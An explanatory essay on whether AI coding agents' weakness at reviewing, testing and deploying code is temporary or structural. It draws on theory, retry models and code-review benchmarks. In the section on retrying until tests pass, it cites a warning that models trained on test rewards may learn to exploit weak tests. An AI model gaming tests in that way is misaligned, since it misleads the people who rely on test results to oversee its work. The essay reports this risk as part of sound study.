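# Whether AI coding agents' weakness at reviewing, testing and deploying software is temporary or structural

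## What review, testing and deployment involve, and what a structural limit would be

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it judges a task done. These agents now write much of the code at leading software companies. Producing software also involves checking the code, testing it, putting it into use and repairing it when it fails, and on several measures agents do worse at this work than at writing code. The difference may be a temporary gap, which better models, training or tools of the present kind would remove, or a structural limit, which would remain despite such improvements. "Structural" covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

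### From request to running software

A manager at a hypothetical online shop writes an issue, an entry in the project's task list, asking for returning customers to get 10 percent off any order of €100 or more. This requires a new rule in the checkout code and a migration, a script that changes how the database stores data. The migration adds a column to the orders table to record which discount each order received, and an index on that column so that the accountants can find discounted orders quickly.

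Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, describe the usual route for a code change. A developer takes an issue, edits the code on a separate branch, commits the edits and opens a pull request, which is a request to have the changes reviewed and merged. Colleagues inspect the changes, ask for modifications and merge them into the main code. The team later packages the merged code as a release. An agent can now do the steps up to and including opening a pull request alone. When a developer assigns an issue to the Copilot agent on GitHub, a widely used code-hosting platform, the agent starts up on a virtual machine, finds the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and opens a draft pull request.

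Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Suppose the agent wrote `total > 100` where the issue specifies "€100 or more". An order of exactly €100 then gets no discount, and a test with an expected price of €90 fails. The agent reads the failure message, corrects the comparison and runs the tests again. Agents also write such tests themselves. By default, though, GitHub does not run the project's automated workflows on a Copilot pull request until a person approves them, because those workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets.

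The next step is code review, in which reviewers read a proposed change to find defects and decide whether it should be merged. They usually start from the diff, which shows the lines that the change adds and removes. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists knowledge transfer, team awareness and shared ownership of the code among the other aims of review.

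The shop's second defect may be caught or missed at this stage. Everyone on the sales team knows never to discount a sale item twice, but nobody put that rule in the issue, so the agent's code takes 10 percent off sale items too. The diff looks clean, and the tests pass because the agent derived them from the same issue. Only a reviewer who knows what the manager meant will object. Many real reviews come with neither thorough tests nor a formal specification, as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) points out, so the reviewer has to judge correctness from a plain-language requirement and the code. Agents seem to find omissions hard to notice. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents review software specifications, they satisfied on average only 22.8% of the grading criteria about omissions, and did better at spotting ambiguities and contradictions in the text.

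Agents already review code. Since August 2026, GitHub (2026) has let Copilot automatically review pull requests that bots open, including those from its own coding agent. The shop could therefore have one agent write the code for the discount and another check it.

Deployment follows the merge and means putting software into use, including configuration, release and rollback. The shop's release runs the migration first, because the new code needs the new column. In PostgreSQL, a common database system, a standard index build blocks all writes to the table until it finishes. The CONCURRENTLY option avoids the block, but the agent's script leaves it out. Nobody notices on the test database, where the table has only 200 orders and the build takes milliseconds. The live table has 300 million orders, so the build takes many minutes, during which no customer can place an order. An experienced reviewer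 might suspect trouble from reading the script, but the failure appears only at production size and under live traffic.

Teams plan around this danger. GitLab's *Migration Style Guide* forbids any migration that requires taking an installation offline. Even careful teams can still have outages. GitHub (2021) lost several core services for 2 hours and 50 minutes when the last step of a migration on a large table, a rename, deadlocked many of the database copies that handle read requests. The remaining copies could not handle the load. Schema migrations were routine at GitHub, but the engineers had not seen this failure before.

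Hilton's (2017) *Reliable releases and rollbacks* explains that Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, assume that every new release may contain a bug. They therefore start with a canary, a release to a small share of users for a limited time, and compare those users' error rate with everyone else's. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests and receives 5% of the traffic. The overall error rate is then 1%, and engineers can roll back before the other users are affected. A canary would not have protected the shop, because its old and new checkout code share one database and the index build blocks both. Rolling back the checkout code would not help either; someone has to find the running build and cancel it. Finding and repairing the cause of a failure in running software is called incident response.

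Agents have a smaller established role in these last steps. Demirer and colleagues classify the tools they studied as automating work as far as the pull request, but not the release, which ordinary scripts mostly carry out. But an agent can run the same commands as an engineer. *DEVOPS-GYM* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can diagnose running programs. To find a memory leak, for instance, an agent must call monitoring tools repeatedly and work out from the changing readings which process is at fault.

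### Scoring a reviewer and a test suite

A reviewer's work can be measured by precision, the share of the reviewer's comments that are correct, and recall, the share of real defects that the reviewer finds. If a pull request contains ten defects and a reviewer leaves eight comments, six that each identify a different defect and two that are mistaken, precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. Neither figure means much alone, because a reviewer who objects to every line will have high recall but be useless.

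Measuring recall requires a full list of the defects, which nobody has for real code. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a substitute. A language model compared 339 agent-written changes with reference solutions that the agents never saw, and wrote 882 review comments about the differences. Recall is then the share of those comments that a reviewer also makes. On 100 pull requests that people had reviewed, the same comparison method recovered about 81% of the human comments, which is decent support for the list. But the list covers only differences from one good solution, so a reviewer gets no credit for finding a genuine problem outside it.

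Tests rely on a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether a program's output on a given input is right. In the €100 test, the oracle is the figure €90, which someone worked out from the request. The agent's test for sale items also has an oracle, but that oracle is wrong because it comes from an issue that omits the rule. Trustworthy oracles are generally scarce, and theorists call this the oracle problem.

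Engineers can measure how well a test suite detects faults by deliberately adding faults to the program. A mutant is a copy of the program with one such fault, such as `>` in place of `>=` in the discount rule. Tests that try only orders of €50 and €150 pass on both the original and the mutant, but a test at €100 detects the fault. The mutation score is the share of mutants that a suite detects, so a suite that detects 15 out of 20 scores 75%. However, mutation can only change code that exists. The shop's program has no rule about sale items, so no mutant can break that rule, and the suite can score 100% even though the shop discounts its sale items twice.

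### Four meanings of "structural"

The strongest claim is that a task is impossible in principle, for people and machines alike. Computer science has undecidability theorems of this kind, which show that no procedure can answer certain questions correctly for every possible program. A proof that covers the task engineers actually set would support the claim. A proof about all programs does not rule out checking the discount rule, because prices come in whole cents and a computer can quickly try every order total up to a million euros. If any person or machine performs the task reliably, that counts against the claim.

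A weaker claim is that the task is possible but present training methods cannot teach it. One reason to suspect this is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, works best where a computer can easily score each attempt. Tests can score a bug fix, but there is no similarly easy way to score the judgement that a feature will annoy customers. The claim would gain support if review scores stayed flat over several generations of models while coding scores rose, even after training aimed at review itself and with the same information and tools available throughout. If review scores rose with ordinary new releases, that would be evidence against the claim.

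*A Survey on Large Language Model Impact on Software Evolvability and Maintainability* (2026) uses "structural" to mean, roughly, weaknesses that better prompting, tuning or training data do not readily fix. It supports this label with 34 quotations from studies that report compilation failures, wrong outputs, poor design and similar problems. The quotations show that the models of the time failed in these ways, but not whether later training would help. Compilation failures in particular seem unlikely to be a lasting limit, since an agent can run the compiler and read the errors. Tang and colleagues offer a more testable explanation for weaknesses in operations work. They suspect that agents misuse build and monitoring tools because models have seldom trained on records of people using them. If so, the weakness is temporary and can be fixed by collecting such records and training on them.

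The third meaning concerns information that the agent never receives. No model can reliably infer the shop's policy on sale items from a diff and an issue that leave it out. This kind of limit can be tested by giving the same model the missing facts. A sharp rise in its score would show that missing information was the obstacle, while little change would point to another cause. In the index build example, an agent that adds CONCURRENTLY once it learns that the table has 300 million rows was missing a fact, but an agent that knows the size and still omits the option lacks skill.

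Luo and colleagues ran an experiment close to this. Their AI reviewers worked from the final diff and the repository, either alone or with the writing agent's trajectory, which records its messages, commands and failed attempts. Mean recall was 23.0% without the trajectory and 25.9% with all of it. When the reviewer first turned the trajectory into a list of questions tied to specific events, recall reached 30.4%. For the 51 comments that explained why a change failed its task outright, the same method raised recall from 22.9% to 40.4%. Missing information therefore accounts for part of the weakness, but even with the trajectory, reviewers missed about 70% of the reference comments. Part of the gain may also come from the original request, which the trajectory contains and which reviewers with only the diff did not receive.

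More material can make reviews worse. On changes written by GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three coding models, the full record slightly lowered recall. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) found that review quality fell each time models received more context, and attributes this to how models handle long inputs rather than to a poor choice of content. An agent can fail to use a fact in its input, which suggests that the weakness comes from training.

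In the fourth meaning, the obstacle lies with people: their limited time to check what agents produce, the rules that require their approval, or the need for someone to answer for the result. Even if an agent could review code as well as the shop's best engineer, the discount would still have to wait if company policy required a human to approve it. GitHub's documentation for its coding agent describes a similar rule. In projects that require approvals, approval from the person who asked Copilot for a change doesn't count, so someone else must approve it. Such rules can change quickly, though. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a new setting, off by default, that lets administrators count Copilot's own approval towards merging for chosen repositories and file paths.

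Accountability requirements may loosen more slowly. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents have made mandatory human review redundant, but it still reserves human approval for high-risk changes, novel architecture and regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility. Evidence for this fourth meaning of a structural limit would be an agent that performs as well as people in a blind comparison but still needs their approval. If a company dropped the human check and more defects then reached its customers, that would be evidence against it, because the check would have been making up for a weakness in the agent.

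### The human baseline

Human reviewers miss many defects. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 participants, most of them working developers, to review a Java change of about 140 lines. Each version contained an ordinary bug and one of two security flaws. About half the participants, 76, found the ordinary bug. Of the 80 whose version allowed SQL injection, a textbook attack in which a user's input alters a database command, 52 found the flaw. The other 66 had code that wrongly accepted a negative quantity, and only 14 of them noticed. The researchers then told those who had missed the security flaw that the code contained a vulnerability, but 60 still did not find it.

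A claim about a limit in AI in particular needs a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same task under the same conditions. The human participants caught the missing quantity check in the second version at a rate of 21%. If an agent reviewed that version a hundred times and also caught it in 21 runs, the cause would more likely lie in the task or the information available, and the failures would not be evidence of a limit peculiar to AI. If people did much better from the same diff, with the same time and tools, then the agent would lack something they have.

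The conditions of a comparison between agents and people matter because human scores vary widely. In *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), reviewers found about 43% of defects when reading freely and 35% with a checklist, and earlier work cited there found that inspections caught anywhere from 20% to 93% of defects. An agent can therefore look strong or weak depending on which human figure it is compared with. A colleague who attended a sales meeting also has information the agent lacks, so comparing the two measures access to information as well as skill.

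Two reviewers with equal scores may also find different defects. If an agent and an engineer each find five of ten defects, together they may find all ten, or only five if both find the same ones. An engineer who finds no more defects than the agent may therefore still be worth keeping in the process, if they are different defects. Monperrus concedes that correlated misses, where two reviewers overlook the same defects, are a risk when one family of models both writes and reviews the code, and proposes requiring several independent agents to agree.

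## What theory says about the limits of checking software

### Rice's theorem

The best-known impossibility result about checking programs is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. It concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. "Takes 10 percent off every order of €100 or more" is a semantic property, while "has fewer than 50 lines" is not. The theorem is that for any semantic property that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether it has that property.

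The proof shows that such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program computes the shop's discount correctly. Take any program A and input i, and write a new program that runs A on i, ignores the result and then computes the discount correctly. If A stops on i, the new program is correct. If A runs forever, the new program never produces a price, so it is incorrect. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether A stops on i, which no algorithm can do in general.

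Many useful checkers are still possible, because the theorem applies only to a checker that has to handle every program, always answer and never be wrong. A compiler's type checker avoids this limit by rejecting some programs that would have run without error. A code reviewer can similarly send back any change that is too complicated to follow.

Rice's theorem also gives no reason to expect people to do better than machines. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ with n above 2, and stop on finding some. That program runs forever only if Fermat's Last Theorem is true, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove. If a computer could in principle carry out human reasoning, Rice's theorem applies to human reviewers too. Even if it couldn't, there is no evidence that any person can decide every case. So Rice's theorem can't explain why an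 agent would review code worse than an engineer does.

Real computers have finite memory, so questions about the programs on them are decidable in principle, but answering them can take impractically long. A function of two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

### Tests and the oracle problem

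Engineers therefore test a sample of inputs. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra pointed out in 1969 that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. A program that passes a thousand tests can still fail on an untested input. The shop's index build passed on a table of 200 orders and then blocked a table of 300 million.

Random testing can still support a statistical claim, but strong claims require very long tests. To show by testing alone that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need to run it for about a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, which is much higher than what an online shop needs.

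A test also needs an oracle, which is a way to decide whether the software behaved correctly. The standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), defines a test oracle as a partial function that takes a sequence of inputs and observations and returns true or false. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right, as judged by an imagined ground truth that always gives the right answer. In general, no oracle can be both. The survey also notes that researchers had spent nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, and that none of this work helps to decide what the output should be.

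Some oracles need no knowledge of the particular program. Almost nobody wants a crash, so a tool can feed a program random inputs and report whatever makes it crash. An earlier version of the program can serve as the oracle for behaviour that should stay the same. Testers can also check relations between runs. For example, putting the same items into the shop's basket in a different order should not change the price. But a plausible relation can be wrong. Under the shop's rule, an order of €99 costs €99 and an order of €100 costs €90, so an agent that tested whether adding an item never lowers the total would report a bug in correct code.

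Barr and colleagues write that when no such source is available, the last resort is a person, who may know the field's informal expectations and norms. Agents can use crashes and earlier versions as well as anyone, but they can't use an unwritten policy such as the one on sale items. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends using mutants to check the tests that an agent writes for its own code. This shows how well the tests detect changes in the code, but not whether their expected results are right.

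Oracles are usually software too, so they can have bugs. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, examined τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests by changing a database. Its scoring function computed the expected result by resetting the database and applying a reference solution, but did not then restore the agent's changes. Chen's own test setup scored each session a second time after it ended, so the second score was based on the reference solution instead of the agent's work. Correcting this cut the measured success rate over 4,320 sessions from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agent ranked first.

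### When checking is easier than producing

However, many answers are much easier to check than to find. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check, and a computer can confirm in a single pass that a list is sorted. If software is like this, agents that write good code should soon review it well too, and the present gap is temporary. This argument is related to the thesis that AI improves fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check.

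Testing works well for finding bugs, because a single input that anyone can run can support the claim that a program has a defect. Agents already find such inputs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports that agents working on problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site, exposed hundreds of wrong programs that the official tests had accepted. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes an agent that searches for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs. One of these inputs revealed an error that the benchmark's own tests had missed.

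Approving a pull request is harder than demonstrating a defect, because the reviewer in effect vouches that no serious defect remains for any input, which no single run can establish. The rules for what the software should do are also often incomplete. A sudoku has a full set of rules and a contest problem has a precise statement, often with a reference solution that supplies the right output, but the shop's discount had neither. Reviewers may also not know what the writer learned while making the change. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect agents to get better at demonstrating defects, but less reason to expect them to be able to certify a change as safe soon.

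### Retrying until the tests pass

An agent can often keep trying until its code passes the tests. Suppose a share c of its attempts is correct, and the tests pass every correct attempt and a share f of the wrong ones. A random attempt is correct and passes with probability c, and is wrong but passes with probability (1 − c)f. The share of accepted work that is correct is therefore

c / (c + (1 − c)f).

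With c = 0.3 and f = 0.2, this is 0.30/0.44, or 68%. An agent with a single try delivers correct work 30% of the time, wrong work 14% of the time and nothing otherwise. With ten tries it nearly always delivers something, and the work it delivers is correct 68% of the time. A thousand tries give the same 68%, because every attempt faces the same tests with the same blind spots. Better tests (f = 0.05) raise the figure to 90%, and a better programmer (c = 0.6) with the original tests raises it to 88%.

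Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) make this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They collected many models' solutions to two sets of short Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, and ran much larger test suites on the solutions that had passed the original tests. Among these, weaker models' solutions failed the larger suites more often. Several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, however often they retried.

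When tasks differ in difficulty, retrying until the tests pass can lower the share of accepted solutions that are correct. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Its attempts are correct 87% of the time on the easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on the hard ones. A quarter of all wrong attempts pass the tests. These figures imply that 84% of accepted solutions are correct if the model gets one attempt per task. If it retries every task until something passes, this falls to 72%, because most of the retries go to the hard tasks, where only 37% of accepted solutions are correct. In a separate experiment, the researchers penalized each accepted bug at four times the value of a correct solution. With that penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models.

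*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extends this analysis. For N independent attempts at tasks of equal difficulty, the chance of ending with correct work is the share above multiplied by 1 − ((1 − c)(1 − f))ᴺ, which approaches the same ceiling. The paper also found that f is higher for more capable models. Only 1.5% of wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, passed the original HumanEval tests, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o. Presumably a better programmer's remaining mistakes are subtler. A test suite that was good enough for an older agent may therefore catch a smaller share of a newer agent's errors, even though the newer agent makes fewer.

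Real tests also reject correct work, which the simple formula leaves out. If the tests in the example also failed half of all correct attempts, the ceiling would drop from 68% to 52%. Model-written tests can be far worse. *VerifierBench* (2026) reports on one batch of 222 model-written checkers in which 68 to 75, depending on the condition, rejected everything they were given. The test suite in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) had 28 known defects, of which 24 made it reject correct work and two let wrong work through. The researchers had first blamed the model under test in all but one case.

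The ceiling applies to blind retrying against fixed tests. Coding agents usually read the failure message and revise, which can raise c from one attempt to the next, though these messages can't reveal defects that the tests miss. Agents can also lower f by finding new failing inputs, as the contest studies show. The limit therefore comes from the particular tests, not from AI in general. It still matters for training because developers often reward models for code that passes tests. In the example, 32% of the rewarded attempts would be wrong, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained this way may learn to exploit weak tests.

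### Reviewers who miss the same defects

A team can also add a second reviewer. If each of two reviewers misses a share m of defects, and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m). For reviewers who each miss 60%, this is 36% if the misses are independent and 48% at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1 it is 60%, so the second reviewer catches nothing new. If each reviewer tends to catch what the other misses, the share that both miss could be as low as 20%.

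Reviewers who work separately may still tend to miss the same defects. Suppose half of all defects are subtle, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of missing any one of them. The other half are plain, and the chance is 30%. Each reviewer then misses 60% of defects overall. Two reviewers will both miss 45%, rather than the 36% expected if their misses were independent, because the subtle defects tend to fool both.

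Engineers of safety-critical systems had proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of the same program, all the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. They hoped that different teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran the classic test of this assumption, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, from the same specification, that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a trusted version.

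Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults the researchers found involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Common training at one university does not explain the pattern, because the shared failures they analysed occurred across both universities.

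Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other applications. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence assumption predicts, not that it never works. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The question has become practical again because, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes, language models have made programs so much cheaper that people are experimenting with many implementations of one specification.

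AI checkers also tend to miss the same errors. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight AI judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one barely helped on MATH-500. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it raised the share of correct final answers by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. The data come from older models, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

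*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports a newer experiment on code. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed short programs by Claude Haiku 4.5, including 110 that had passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. One reading caught 10.7% of these defective programs, and eight readings together caught 30.0%. Eight independent readings at the same rate would have caught about 60%. The eight readings also raised false alarms on 16.0% of correct programs. Twenty pooled readings from three sets of auditors caught 48.2% of the defective programs and raised false alarms on 36.0% of the correct ones.

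Those twenty readings missed 57 of the defective programs entirely. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these cases the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests expected. This suggests that unclear specifications caused many of the misses, but Dong did the analysis after seeing the results, and one of the raters was the agent that had run the study. Unclear specifications also can't explain every miss, because with more models and readings, at least one auditor flagged 43 of the 68 programs that the raters put in this category. Adding one sentence that told the auditor to look for what the visible tests do not cover raised recall by 30.9 percentage points and false alarms by 20.7. Part of the low recall therefore came from how Dong set up the review rather than from a fixed limit of the model.

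Using a model from another company may reduce the overlap, but the evidence is thin. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, Otterson (2026) had one model write tests, then asked either the same model or one from another provider to catch the mutants those tests missed. The share caught was about 18 percentage points higher for the outside model. However, the pilot was small, a single run accounted for much of the difference, and technical failures in one of the setups contributed to it. An earlier analysis had found an overwhelming advantage for the outside model, but almost all of it came from an output limit that cut off the original model's replies.

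A different kind of checker may help more than another model. In a second study, Dong used ordinary code to check whether the numbers in scientific reports matched their source files. The code caught all 49 reports with mismatches but missed all 25 in which the same false result appeared in the report, the results file and the log. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25.

### Machine-checked proof

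The main way around the limits of testing is formal verification, in which someone states in logic what a program must do and then proves that it does so for every permitted input. A computer checks each step of the proof. In Dafny, a programming language built for this purpose, an automatic solver does much of the reasoning and the programmer supplies hints, such as a condition that remains true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, a language that mathematicians also use, the proofs tend to be more explicit. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the checker only has to check the proof it receives and can reject any program that comes without one.

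A proof therefore provides the short evidence that an approval otherwise lacks. It also removes the ceiling on retries. Stroebl and colleagues point out that a proof checker has no false positives, so f is zero and all accepted work meets its specification. An agent that finds a valid proof in only 1% of independent attempts has a more than 99% chance of finding one within 500 attempts, and nobody needs to review the failures.

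The traditional drawback of formal proof is the labour it takes. The original proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years. Agents could reduce this a great deal. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verification tool for the Rust language, and 27% in Lean. The sets of tasks differed, so these figures do not rank the languages. On the narrower task of getting existing Dafny programs through the verifier, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. These results are strong evidence that present training methods can teach this kind of checking, although most of the tasks were far smaller than a commercial codebase.

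The models in that study were given the specification. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) also tested whether models could write specifications from plain-language descriptions. The best model produced a sound and complete specification for only about half of the tasks. Its success rate on proofs in Lean was below 5% with a single attempt. More attempts and better models can raise that figure without anyone having to trust the model, because the proof checker rejects every invalid proof, but no comparable tool catches wrong specifications.

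A proof shows only that a program does what its specification states. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The shop could specify that orders of €100 or more cost 90% of their total and all other orders cost their full total. An agent could prove its code correct for every order, and the shop would still discount its sale items twice. Similarly, a proof that the migration adds the right column and index would not show that customers cannot place orders while it runs, unless the specification also covered the database's locks and how long the index takes to build.

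So someone who knows what the shop wants must still check the specification. This can be much less work than reviewing the code, because a specification can be shorter and doesn't have to explain how the program achieves its result. Agents can help by asking about concrete cases drawn from the specification, such as what a customer should pay for a basket of sale items worth €120, but the manager has to supply the answers.

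## Benchmarks of code review

A code review benchmark gives an AI reviewer a set of pull requests and compares its comments with an answer key, which lists the problems a good review would raise. In July 2026, a reviewer that used Claude Fable 5, then one of Anthropic's strongest models, found 65% of the listed problems in one company's pull requests, weighted by severity. Most other published results are for weaker models, which typically found at most a third. None of these benchmarks measured how well people do under the same conditions, and the scores depend heavily on where the answer key comes from.

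### Two kinds of answer key

Some benchmarks take their answer key from the comments human reviewers made on each pull request, and others from defects found after the merge. Suppose a colleague reviews the shop's discount change and points out that it discounts sale items twice. The agent fixes this, the team merges the change, and the index build then blocks the orders table. An answer key made from review comments would list only the sale-item problem, while one made from later defects would list only the index build. An AI reviewer that warned only about the index build would score 0% on the first key and 100% on the second.

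When a benchmark's answer key consists of human comments, the human reviewers have perfect recall by definition. An AI reviewer can't exceed their recall because it gets no credit for finding a real defect that they overlooked. Some scoring methods count such a finding as a false alarm. The key may also include comments about taste or local custom, which are hard to infer from the code.

When the answer key is made from defects found later, by contrast, the human reviewers would score zero, since they evidently missed every defect on it before the team merged the code. The key also omits the defects they caught, which were probably easier. An AI reviewer's low score on such a key therefore doesn't show that people would do better, because people had missed all of those defects too.

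### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

The result for Claude Fable 5 comes from DoorDash, a food-delivery company that built a benchmark called DashBench from 105 of its own past pull requests. Some were changes the company later had to revert or repair, and others were clean changes, included to test for false alarms. An AI judge and the engineers who had written the code both assessed possible problems, and staff resolved disagreements by hand. The engineers often missed valid problems and accepted weak claims. The final answer key lists 832 problems, 40 of them critical.

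Most of the reviewers in the test worked in two stages. One model, the scout, marked suspicious places in the change, and another investigated them and dropped the concerns it judged unfounded. The best combination used Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, as the scout and Claude Fable 5 as the investigator. It found 80% of the critical problems, 78% of the high-severity ones and 47% of the minor ones. DoorDash's headline recall of 65.2% gives a critical problem eight times the weight of a minor one. With all problems weighted equally, the combination found about 57% of them. Of the 669 comments, 537 (80%) were correct.

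Weighted recall was 45.8% when the same scout was paired with Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker Anthropic model, as the investigator. Better models therefore seem to improve review, as expected if the gap is temporary. Using a scout mattered at least as much, because Opus 4.8 reached only 20.2% without one.

These figures probably overstate recall. The answer key contains only problems that at least one participant or tool had raised, so a defect that all of them missed doesn't lower any score. But DoorDash has less reason than a seller of review tools to favour a particular result, and the winning combination was not the one it uses in production.

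CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, reported in *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra caught about 4% more known bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On difficult reviews, which require connecting the change with code in other files, the relative gain was 20%. CodeRabbit calls the overall result early and directional. If it holds up, the newer model improved most on the harder reviews.

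### Defects that escaped human review

The most detailed benchmark of later defects is *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026). It starts from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from open-source Python projects and the code changes that fixed them. For each fix, the researchers ran `git blame` on the altered lines to find the commit that had last changed each one, then looked up the pull request that contained that commit. They kept a case only if this search led to a single pull request. They also had Claude Opus 4.5 remove cases that it judged a more careful review could not have prevented. Of the 500 bugs in the human-checked part of SWE-bench, 174 remained, 63 of them from the web framework Django.

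In one of these cases, Django could crash when a developer deleted an index on columns that also had a uniqueness constraint, because the code found two matches where it expected one. An AI reviewer receives the earlier pull request and succeeds if any of its comments identifies this fault.

A reviewer's known-defect detection rate is the share of cases in which it succeeds. Because a pull request can have other problems, Pereira and colleagues also report a usefulness rate, the share of comments that identify the known defect or make another valid suggestion. They tested four models both with a single request and with self-revision, in which the model repeatedly criticizes and rewrites its own review. They also tested Gemini Code Assist, a commercial Google product. The figures below are averages over three AI judges.

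| Reviewer | Defects found, single request | Defects found, self-revision | Useful comments, self-revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.9% | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 23.4% | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14.0% | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.1% | 13.4% | 61.2% |

Gemini Code Assist, which uses its own undisclosed set-up, found 8.1% of the defects, although the judges considered 78.0% of its comments useful. A team that looked only at the quality of the comments would not notice how much the product misses. The usefulness rates are unreliable, however, because the judges disagreed. For GPT-5-mini with self-revision, one judge accepted 97.5% of the comments and another 41.7%. The judges agreed much better on detection, where their estimates for the same reviews ranged from 28% to 37%.

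The two GPT-5 models did better on high-severity defects than on medium ones. With self-revision, GPT-5.2 found 45.8% of the high-severity defects and 27.0% of the medium ones, and GPT-5-mini found 48.8% and 26.0%. The two weaker models showed no clear difference between the two severity levels.

A detection rate of one third is a poor guide to what current agents can do. GPT-5.2, the strongest named model in the test, is well behind the models of late 2026. The four models also received only the title, description and diff. They couldn't open other files or run code, which coding agents routinely do. However, the bugs and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which would raise the detection rate.

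Some cases may also be unfair to the reviewer, because `git blame` finds the last change to a line, which isn't always the change that introduced the fault. In the Django case, GPT-5.2 described the pull request in one comment as using newer Python syntax for sets and dictionaries throughout. The pull request may therefore have been a clean-up that touched the faulty code without causing the fault. If so, a reviewer would have had little reason to look for a bug there.

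Pereira and colleagues conclude that agents should assist human reviewers but not decide what to merge. The results support using agents as a second check, since GPT-5.2 found a third of the defects in code that projects had already accepted. But the results can't show that an agent reviews worse than a person, because no new group of people reviewed the same 174 pull requests.

### Problems that human reviewers raised

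*SWE-PRBench* scores models against the comments that human reviewers made on 350 pull requests. Its author ran eight models on 100 of the pull requests. Given the diff and a short summary, the models found 21% to 31% of the issues the human reviewers had raised, according to the results table, though the abstract gives the lower end as 15%. DeepSeek V3 found the most, followed closely by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper estimates that the models trail human performance by 20 to 40 percentage points, but this assumes that a second human reviewer would find 50% to 70% of the issues.

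When Claude Sonnet 4.6 also received details of the surrounding code, its combined score for recall, precision and other qualities fell from 0.190 to 0.135. Long inputs are an unlikely cause, although the paper attributes the drop in all eight models to them. The inputs ranged from about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, a few pages of text at most, which these models can easily handle. The software that prepared the inputs also left out any file that did not fit, so on larger changes the models may not have seen all the code that the human reviewers had commented on. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about agents that choose which files to read.

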